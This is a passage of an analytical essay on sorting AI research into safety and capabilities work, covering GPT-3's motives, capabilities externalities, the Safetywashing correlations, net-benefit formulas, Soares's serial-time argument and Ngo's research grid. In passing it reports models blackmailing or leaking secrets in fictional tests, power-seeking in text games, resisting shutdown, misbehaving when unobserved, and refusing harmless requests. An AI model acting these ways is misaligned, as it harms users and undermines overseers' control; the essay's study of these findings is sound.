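These results assume that the founders described their motives accurately. The company-level answers are unclear because the founders describe their own plan, which OpenAI as a whole didn't necessarily share. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said that the group had been making a bet on "scaling plus safety" within a larger organisation, and left to build one wholly devoted to it. The managers who approved the spending may also have had different reasons from the researchers. In its footnote, Anthropic distinguishes the justification for the expense, which the scaling laws supplied, from the underlying motivation. A prediction that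 a bigger model will perform better is a good reason to build one even if nobody plans to study human values with it.

The scaling laws are harder to classify than GPT-3 under the immediate-aim rule. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said that a model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80 percent of the time. He thought studying such jumps might prepare researchers for abrupt changes in more powerful systems. A project designed to warn of dangerous jumps would have an immediate safety aim. A general formula for performance has a weaker claim to the safety label, since it is at least as useful for deciding how large a model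 to build.

The immediate aim of GPT-3 was a more capable language model, which fits the descriptions given by Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that large models were almost part of the infrastructure, "blank" at first and probably unaligned, and that their direction depended on what people built on them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described capabilities as a central pillar with safety research wrapped around it, and gave language-model training as an example of the pillar. Under Anthropic's 2023 categories, training GPT-3 would also count as capabilities research. *Defining alignment research* would classify it the same way, since Ngo uses scaling as the central example of engineering for average performance, which his grid labels capabilities research.

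GPT-3 should not count towards a safety share. A rule that classified it as safety research would let almost any developer count its largest training runs, provided somebody sincerely hoped to study the resulting model. The founders may be truthful about their ultimate aim, and a historian would want to know it, but that aim doesn't describe what the computing power was used to produce.

### Mixed motives and professed aims

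The obvious objection to intent labels is that people have mixed motives and can easily claim the one that earns the label. The scaling work shows how hard it is to establish motives afterwards. In a 2023 account, the wish to experiment with human values was one motivation among others, while in a 2024 account RLHF was the whole reason. This doesn't mean anyone lied, since people speak loosely in conversation and remember their reasons selectively. But all these accounts were given after GPT-3, by people who by then ran a company known for its concern with safety.

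Arguments about intent also tend to become arguments about character. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who ask whether a laboratory's alignment research is real often want to know whether the researcher is a good person. TW123 would ask instead whether the work has a chance of reducing existential risk, and whether the market, the government or social status already provides enough incentive to do it. The first question belongs to the impact criterion, but the second can help an assessor label by intent, because a stated safety aim is more informative when the work has no other obvious reward.

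Anthropic's conduct in 2022 and 2023 gives some evidence of its intent. The company says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That fits a safety aim, but a company that wanted to keep its methods from competitors would do the same. Anthropic also says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. This is better evidence of a safety aim because customers might have paid for Claude, which makes the delay harder to explain commercially. Caution about an unfinished product could still explain some of the delay.

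Defenders of intent labels can reply that institutions such as aid agencies and tax authorities routinely judge purpose, partly from documents that people wrote before spending the money. A 2019 request for computing power that explained why OpenAI should train GPT-3 would be better evidence of intent than any number of later interviews, particularly because its writer would have had little reason to think about a future safety share. This reply answers much of the objection about memory but less of the one about insincerity, since people can write a proposal to fit the label as easily as an abstract.

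Even perfect evidence of intent would not show whether the work made AI safer. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, writing that it must try to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

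## Measuring a method's effect on safety and on capabilities

The impact criterion is easiest to apply to a single method. Researchers can train one model with the method and one without it, run the same tests on both and compare the scores. The comparison does not measure the method's effect on the world outside those tests, but its result does not depend on how the researchers describe their work or why they did it.

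### The safety-capabilities balance

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, recommends measuring a method's capabilities externality, meaning its side effect on general capabilities, alongside its safety gain. This requires a safety metric, such as accuracy when somebody is trying to fool the model, and a stand-in for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika credit a method with improving the balance between safety and capabilities only if it makes the model safer than rising capabilities would have made it by default.

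Model A is the starting point in a comparison of three models. Model B does better than A on the safety metric and no better on general capabilities, while model C does better on both. Reporting only the safety metric would make B and C look like the same kind of progress. B is the clearer improvement because C also has a capabilities externality, and extra capability can reduce risk or increase it. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm.

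Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their worked example. It warns operators when a model receives an input unlike its training data. They plot image models' performance at this task against the models' ImageNet accuracy. Ordinary models that classify photographs better also tend to detect anomalies better, so the points form a rising trend. A method that merely raises accuracy moves a model along the trend, and the model ends up no safer than others of the same accuracy. The plot shows that a method can also improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, which puts its model above the trend.

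Pursuing some goals that sound like safety goals raises capabilities almost by definition. Truthfulness, for example, can mean accuracy, calibration (giving probabilities that match how often one is right) or honesty. Greater accuracy is a gain in general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Their other example is training a model on user preferences. Developers of search engines and translation systems have long done this to improve their products, and users asking for summaries or code prefer a smarter model. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, to keep the effect on capabilities small.

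Work that improves capabilities can also improve measures of safety. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A capabilities team could truthfully report the robustness and monitoring gains as safety results.

### An illustrative formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would behave badly. A method that added 1 safety point and 0.01 capability points would have a ratio of 100 and beat one that added 12 safety points and 1 capability point. Subtraction works better. The following formula is only an illustration of their idea, and they don't propose it themselves:

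excess safety gain = change in safety − b × change in capability

Here b is the slope of the trend across existing models, meaning the number of safety points that usually come with one more capability point. On a plot like the one for anomaly detection, the excess is the height a method gains relative to the trend line.

Suppose b is 0.8. A method that adds 12 safety points and 1 capability point has an excess of 12 − 0.8, or 11.2. A method that adds 8 safety points and 10 capability points has an excess of 8 − 8, or zero, because any ordinary model with 10 more capability points would also have gained 8 safety points. The next table shows how the excess changes if the estimate of b is wrong, and adds a method that damages the model.

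| Hypothetical method | Change in safety | Change in capability | Excess if b = 0.6 | Excess if b = 0.8 | Excess if b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against particular attacks | +12 | +1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Longer general training | +8 | +10 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Deleting part of the network | −4 | −10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The slope barely matters for a method that leaves capabilities almost unchanged. For longer general training, the label depends on the slope, so an assessor who sees a large change in capability should ask for a range of slopes before accepting any excess. A report shouldn't give the excess alone. The damaged model has become less safe, and it gets credit only because it has lost even more capability.

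A negative slope causes a similar problem. If models usually lose half a safety point for each capability point they gain, a method that adds 10 capability points and leaves safety unchanged has an excess of 5. Avoiding the expected decline has some value, but the safety score hasn't risen. I would require a positive change in safety as well as a positive excess, and would publish the changes in safety and capabilities next to the result.

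### The safetywashing study of 2024

The formula requires the slope, which is how much safety scores change as capabilities rise across existing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) was the first large attempt to study this relationship. It measured correlations, which show how closely two scores move together but not how many points one gains when the other rises.

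They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate merely because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total under those weights:

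capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the chat models' results. It ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on the safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they computed the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it is 100 percent if the two scores put the models in the same order and −100 percent if they put them in opposite orders. They called any correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

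| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
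| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks had high correlations. A company could have raised its scores on those just by training a larger model, then announced progress on safety. This wouldn't have worked with WMDP, because larger models did worse on it. But WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so its strong negative correlation is unsurprising. A model's general knowledge predicts its WMDP score about as well as it predicts its QuALITY score.

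Benchmarks on the same topic could correlate with capabilities in opposite directions. Adversarial robustness includes both jailbreaks and ANLI, a set of language questions that its makers selected because they fooled earlier models. ANLI had a correlation of 81.5 percent, while jailbreaks had a negative correlation. Labelling by topic would therefore give the same label to a problem that larger models were already solving and to one that they weren't.

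Two formulas for the same property can differ greatly in how closely they track capabilities. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The more accurate model looks better calibrated because the Brier score adds a term for accuracy to the calibration error. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration methods on one fixed model,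 whose accuracy hardly changes.

Two versions of the study report opposite signs for the correlation between capability and scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model playing text adventures seeks power and breaks ethical rules. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference reports correlations from 0.46 to 0.55 and concludes that power-seeking declines as models improve. Another version reports negative values of nearly the same size, from −46.1 to −53.0 percent. One of them probably reversed the scale. Anyone who puts a slope into the excess formula should first check which end of the scale is safe.

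### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. Two 2026 studies repeated parts of it with newer models. They support the general finding that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability, but also make any single slope seem less trustworthy.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing rank models alike. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, a benchmark's rankings were more strongly related to those of capability benchmarks than to those of other benchmarks in the same group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024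 separately.

BBQ is a bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In one analysis, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one part of BBQ as a safety metric. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

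A benchmark's scoring method can also create a correlation. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the use of a language model to grade answers was a better predictor of similar rankings than whether two benchmarks measured the same concept. A developer who estimates b from two multiple-choice tests may therefore be measuring skill at multiple choice. Using tests with different formats would reduce this problem.

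Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. The correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a study of only seven models could easily have reported a trade-off that wasn't there.

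The relation with capability was just as unstable. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at +0.71. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only +0.16, although that correlation had been +0.85 for the first nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an official R-Judge score of 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results. A method that only made a model more likely to answer "unsafe" could therefore register as a gain in safety.

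AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of the 18 models, possibly in part because it lacked the skill to complete the tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly describes how GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not. The default slope on such tests is negative because harmful tasks take skill to complete.

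Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. The change could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that newer models depart from the trend. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety still varied by developer. This is consistent with developers' methods being able to move a model off the trend line, although the sample included only a few models from each developer.

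*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports more direct evidence of an excess gain. Capability and safety improvements were only partly correlated, and training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater general capability would predict.

"Change in safety" may not be a single quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A method could improve one of these and worsen another. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A study that reports a higher refusal rate should therefore test harmless requests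 too, because neither MMLU nor ImageNet would detect these unnecessary refusals.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the correlation may not be causal. Developers with large budgets may spend more on both computing power and safety training, in which case the trend line already includes the benefits of safety work. The estimated b would then be too high, which would understate a new safety method's effect. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by separately analysing 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Among these models, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7 percent correlation with capability. They also claim only that such correlations should be the starting point for deciding which problems larger models will solve. Wang and colleagues state that none of their comparisons between developers is causal.

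The objection is sound, but it affects only b, the one part of the formula that comes from comparing different models. If researchers train the same model with and without a method, the changes in safety and capability are experimental results. A developer could estimate b better by giving models of several sizes the same safety training, so that they differed in little besides capability.

Ren and colleagues argue against holding the model fixed and dropping b because, they say, norms of this kind haven't lasted. Early research on how well image models handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. If a benchmark becomes popular, somebody will raise the score by using a bigger model.

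A related complaint is that the results depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose. Ren and colleagues concede this. They used models from several families and recalculated the capability scores with one benchmark removed at a time. For base models, no removal had more than a small effect, and for chat models, one removal had a medium effect. But the correlation for WMDP's biology questions was −95.0 percent when they measured capability with only knowledge tests, and −68.9 percent with only mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues' estimates also changed considerably as they added models, so I think this objection is stronger than the sensitivity tests suggest. Researchers who claim an excess gain should name the models they used to estimate the slope, and the claim should still hold when any one model family is removed.

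Others point out that a safety property is worth having even if it improves with scale. People who use a model today don't benefit if only a later, larger one makes fewer false statements. Ren and colleagues agree that such properties are valuable and worth measuring, and they call a strong positive correlation a good outcome if the benchmark captures something that matters. But they argue that safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that ordinary progress won't fix. This is a reasonable reply for a funder, although they acknowledge in the conference version that some highly correlated properties will improve without being fully solved. It also means that a zero excess shows only that the work did no more for safety than an equal gain in capability would have done, not that the work was useless.

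The excess formula can also miss a method that changes the slope itself. Among base models, resistance to human-written jailbreaks fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −79.2 percent. Among chat models the correlation was −31.4 percent, so their extra training had apparently weakened the link. Ren and colleagues want more methods like this, so that future gains in capability also improve safety. Suppose a method changes the slope from −0.3 to +0.4. It may not make today's model any safer, but a successor with 10 more capability points would gain 4 safety points instead of losing 3. Researchers can detect this only by testing the method on models of several sizes.

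Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities, which is close to Anthropic's case for large models. They reply that many neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce stronger models and then study those. Their reply is convincing for most individual methods, since few require a new, more capable model. It is less convincing where the work needs access that developers don't give to outsiders.

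### Work that has no metric

The formula can be applied to a method only if a test exists for what the method is supposed to improve. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika had used anomaly detection as their example two years earlier, so its omission shows how incomplete the coverage was.

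The effects of theory and governance work are even harder to measure. A proof about when an agent would resist being switched off has no before-and-after scores to compare, and neither does a draft treaty or a plan for licensing developers. An assessor should record the excess gain of such work as "not applicable" rather than zero, because a zero would rate it the same as longer general training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* calls it simplistic to demand that all work show a direct reduction in risk, because accidents in complex systems also depend on factors such as safety culture, competitive pressure and regulation. Ren and colleagues object to using abstract arguments to predict how neural networks will behave, but they credit early conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. No benchmark at the time could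 have scored that work.

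## Estimating whether a line of research lowers risk overall

Benchmark scores can show that a method makes a model safer than others of similar capability, but not whether the method makes the world safer, because other developers may use it to build stronger systems sooner. To apply the impact criterion at that scale, an assessor has to compare the world with the research to the world without it.

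The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this approach its usual name, differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had such weapons.

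The principle is easiest to apply when the defence and the weapon are separate projects. In AI research a single paper can speed up both, so the assessor has to work out which effect is larger.

### The net-benefit formula

The assessor needs to estimate how much risk the work removes, how many days it brings capability progress forward, how much harm each of those days does, and what other people would have done anyway. A simple formula combines them:

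net benefit = s − r × t

Here s is the risk the work removes, in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, t is the number of days by which it speeds up AI progress, and r is the risk that each day of speed-up adds. Both s and t are measured relative to a world without the work, so they already account for what others would have done. The work counts as safety research if the result is positive.

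Suppose r is 0.01 percentage points a day. A project that speeds progress by 3 days then adds 0.03 points of risk, and it must remove more than that to lower risk overall. A project that speeds progress by 60 days must remove more than 0.6 points, which is a lot for one line of research. For someone who puts the total probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 0.6 points is 6 percent of that risk.

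Nobody can directly measure r, the risk added by each day that research speeds up AI development. People usually think r is positive because a day's speed-up leaves one day less for safety research, legislation and other preparation. Reasonable people disagree about how much that day is worth, because they hold different views about AI. The safety benefit a project needs in order to lower risk overall is proportional to r.

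| Risk added per day (r) | Risk added by a year's speed-up | Risk a project must remove if t = 3 | Risk a project must remove if t = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 0.37 points | 0.003 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.01 points | 3.65 points | 0.03 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.03 points | 10.95 points | 0.09 points | 1.8 points |

Some people think r is negative, perhaps because they expect that a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead, or because they hope AI will soon help to prevent pandemics. If r were −0.005, a project that did nothing for safety and sped up progress by 60 days would have a net benefit of 0.3 points and would qualify as safety research. Applicants who can choose their own r can therefore decide whether their projects count as safety research.

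The estimate of s depends on how widely the research is adopted as well as on its quality. A training method might remove 0.1 points of risk if every developer used it. If only half of them do, it may remove much less than 0.05, since the least careful developers will probably be the last to adopt it. Optimists expect developers to adopt a safety method willingly if it adds nothing to their costs and makes the product a little better. That is plausible for a method that makes chatbots follow instructions, but less so for one that only prevents rare disasters.

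"Someone else would have done it anyway" is a common defence of work that advances capabilities, but it works only if the project adds something to safety that competitors would have left out. Take a project that would remove 0.2 points of risk and speed progress by 60 days if nobody else were going to do it. Its net benefit would be 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. Now suppose there is a 95 percent chance that a competitor would have found the same technique soon enough to make no difference. The expected speed-up falls to 3 days, which adds 0.03 points of risk. If the competitor would have used the technique only commercially, without the safety gain, s is still 0.2 and the net benefit is 0.17. But if the competitor would have produced the safety gain too, s falls to 0.01 and the net benefit is −0.02.

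### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, rejects the claim that research is good on balance whenever it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most research defended this way does more harm than good, because it uses up time that the slowest part of alignment research needs.

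His toy model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

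Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the alignment work that cannot be done in parallel takes 25 years. If a project immediately completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years, alignment fails, because only 24 years are left for the remaining work. This happens even though the project does 90 percent of the labour and shortens the available time by only 8 percent.

Soares expects research to be easier to divide among many people when it is closer to observing how present systems behave, and more serial when it needs the right concepts. He compares the more serial work to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts anyone could have produced either without years of solitary thought. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas and may need a new generation of researchers to replace those ideas.

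A capabilities researcher might answer that alignment will be easier with a nearly dangerous system to study, and that many more talented people will then want to work on it. Soares doubts that much time would be left by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, developers are bad at keeping secrets, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue. Even if thousands of new researchers arrived, they couldn't shorten work that takes 25 years.

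This is a good argument against counting units of progress. It is a weaker objection to the net-benefit formula, because s measures risk removed, not labour completed. In the toy model, someone who finishes the parallel work early removes no risk if others would have finished it in time anyway, so their s is zero however many person-years they saved.

The model also depends on how much time there is to spare. With ten years to spare, losing two would do no harm. If AGI were only 15 years away, the 25-year pieces would not be finished in time even without the loss. The two years matter only if the time to spare is between zero and two years. An assessor who accepted the model but didn't know the dates might think the time to spare was equally likely to be anything from −20 to +20 years. A two-year speed-up would then turn success into failure in 2 cases out of 40, or 5 percent. If every failure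 meant catastrophe, that would be about 0.007 percentage points of risk a day, close to the 0.01 in the worked example.

The argument depends mainly on whether alignment contains such long serial pieces. Soares says that his numbers are invented, and the historical examples are of people. AI systems might do conceptual work much faster. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and mathematicians could check the result. Ngo is optimistic about automating the science of alignment for a similar reason. He expects major breakthroughs to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, like a new physical theory that makes precise predictions. Soares could reply that a conjecture is stated in concepts that already exist, whereas the slow part of alignment is finding the right concepts.

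Soares makes an exception for some theoretical research that might advance capabilities. He thinks it contributes to the serial work, and that if it succeeded well enough to speed up AI, it would probably have taught people a lot about alignment too. He also expects its researchers to be more careful about what they publish. But he acknowledges that unusual research, if it shortens the time to AGI at all, is more likely to shorten it by a lot. A mainstream result makes less difference because somebody else would often have had the idea within months. An assessor therefore can't set t to zero just because a project is obscure, since a 1 percent chance of a 300-day speed-up has the same expected effect as a certain speed-up of 3 days.

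### Safer systems and bolder use

A safety method can also change how people use AI. If a company finds that its agents make fewer serious mistakes, it may give them more work, wider access to its systems or less supervision. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit.

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year and one task in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, or 1,000 failures a year. A new training method halves the failure rate, which persuades the company to triple the number of tasks. It now has 1,500 failures a year, even though benchmarks would correctly show that the agents had become safer per task.

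To include this effect, an assessor can multiply s by (1 − c), where c is the fraction of the safety gain that bolder use cancels:

net benefit = s × (1 − c) − r × t

If s is 0.05 points and the speed-up adds 0.03 points of risk, the project has a net benefit of 0.02 points with no compensation and no net benefit when c is 40 percent. In the agents example, c is greater than 1 because the company ended up with more failures than it started with. A company that always expanded its use of AI until the danger reached some fixed level would have a c of exactly 1, and no safety method could reduce its risk.

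Nobody knows how large c is for AI. The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled the expected saving in lives. Later research on seat-belt laws found much less compensation, and some of it found none. I expect more compensation in AI, because a company releasing an AI product decides how widely to deploy it according to how safe it is, whereas drivers don't usually decide how many cars to put on the road that way. Some of the extra use would have happened anyway as models became more capable, though, and an assessor shouldn't attribute that part to the safety method.

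### Ngo's objections to sorting research by impact

All of this assumes that someone can estimate s and t for a particular project. Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that this usually isn't possible, and that people should stop trying to classify research case by case.

Ngo's first objection is that important research has effects in unexpected places. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all life. Ngo expects major discoveries about neural networks to be just as widely useful. Scalable oversight, for instance, can catch a model's misbehaviour, but he expects it also to become important for producing training data once unaided people can no longer label AI output correctly. He cites a finding that AI critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training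 data that people had rated as flawless. MIRI thought even its abstract research on the nature of agents might advance capabilities, and kept some of it secret.

He also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is extremely difficult, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, tend to regard most current research as useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, has defended work on both RLHF and language-model agents. The two could agree on every experimental result and still give the same project opposite labels, because they would use different values of r, and probably of s, in the formula. For RLHF, the size of t is also in dispute.

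Ngo's remaining objection is that most machine-learning research is applications research. This is a smaller problem for the impact criterion, because s and t are close to zero for such projects and an assessor can record them as neither safety nor capabilities work.

Research is unpredictable, but that is a better reason to avoid precise estimates than to avoid estimating at all. Nobody knew where the study of barnacles would lead, but most people could have predicted that a cheaper way to train large models would speed up AI. Ngo himself relies on such forecasts when he says which research is valuable.

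### Ngo's grid

In place of case-by-case estimates, Ngo recommends two general properties that he thinks make research valuable for preventing misalignment.

One is a focus on the worst case. Most researchers try to improve a model's average performance, but the misbehaviour that worries alignment researchers may be very rare and may appear mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Every software engineer could in principle build secure systems by default, but this seldom happens unless security is some team's main priority.

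The other property is a scientific approach, which for Ngo means trying to understand how models work and not only making them work. He notes that this alone is too broad, because most research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, will mainly help to design better optimisers. So he narrows it to research on cognition, or what happens inside the model. He borrows the distinction from psychology, where behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only outward behaviour and cognitivists later insisted on studying the mind as well. Ngo argues that if a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, its behaviour becomes hard to predict without knowing about its internal goals and reasoning.

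Together the properties form a grid, with his central examples in each cell:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of the grid and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them.

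In practice, this is mostly a topic criterion, because an assessor can place a paper on the grid by reading it, without forecasting its effects or asking about anyone's motives. The grid describes what the work is about more abstractly than a list of subjects does, so it may last longer. Intent plays some part, since Ngo defines science and engineering by what each mainly aims to do, but this immediate aim is usually visible in the paper. Impact is only the reason for choosing these two properties, and Ngo describes the focus on cognition as a proxy for value.

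So the grid still depends on forecasts of impact. Ngo made one forecast for each kind of research, and anyone who uses the grid applies that forecast to every paper of that kind. Agent foundations gets the strongest alignment label even though some of its researchers feared it would advance capabilities. A study of a model's internal computations would also get a strong label, even if its only use turned out to be making the model cheaper to run.

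Using a spectrum as a label also requires a cutoff. Suppose an assessor gives each cell a point for every step down and every step to the right, so that scaling scores 0 and agent foundations scores 4. (Ngo doesn't propose any scores.) Three of the nine examples count as safety research if the cutoff is at least 3 points, and six do if it is at least 2. Ngo says that where each subfield is placed is inherently subjective, and gives adversarial robustness as an example. Researchers have done plenty of rigorous science on it, but he counts it as engineering because the best defences seem to be unprincipled fixes. Moving it down one row would raise its score from 2 to 3, so it would count as safety research under the stricter cutoff.

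A reply under the post accepts the general idea but proposes different distinctions. It replaces the worst case with robustness, meaning methods for situations where even one failure is unacceptable, as opposed to methods that people can repair after each failure. It replaces cognition with explaining the underlying mechanism, because a researcher can look inside a model and still learn only that changing some setting improves the score. It also favours research that covers human preferences as well as AI systems, and research with precise, preferably mathematical, results. These suggestions are reasonable, but each property added to the grid gives assessors more to weigh, and two assessors may well weigh the properties differently.

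### How well judges agree

If labels are based on judged impact, different judges need to reach similar conclusions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest available test of this, a benchmark of research judgement built from the preferences of experienced safety researchers.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 research proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A Claude model inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote 135 new ones, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

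Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 percent across all the revised judgements. Agreement was higher, at 68 percent, only for revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which a strongly confident ​researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen label on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time.

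With two equally likely answers, chance agreement is 50 percent, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.06 for the original judgements and 0.54 for the final pairs. ETO's topic coders had a kappa of about 0.40, assuming each labelled 30 percent of articles as safety research. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people seem to agree much more easily on what a paper is about than on how good a proposal is.

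The 77 percent was also measured on unusually clear cases. Four researchers compared three proposals for each of 45 questions, which gives about 540 comparisons between proposals on the same question, but only 19 of these passed the tests for confidence and score gap. Most of the benchmark's pairs compare proposals on different questions. The benchmark leaves out doubtful comparisons, whereas a funder has to decide on every application. One researcher also supplied about 40 percent of the final labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person.

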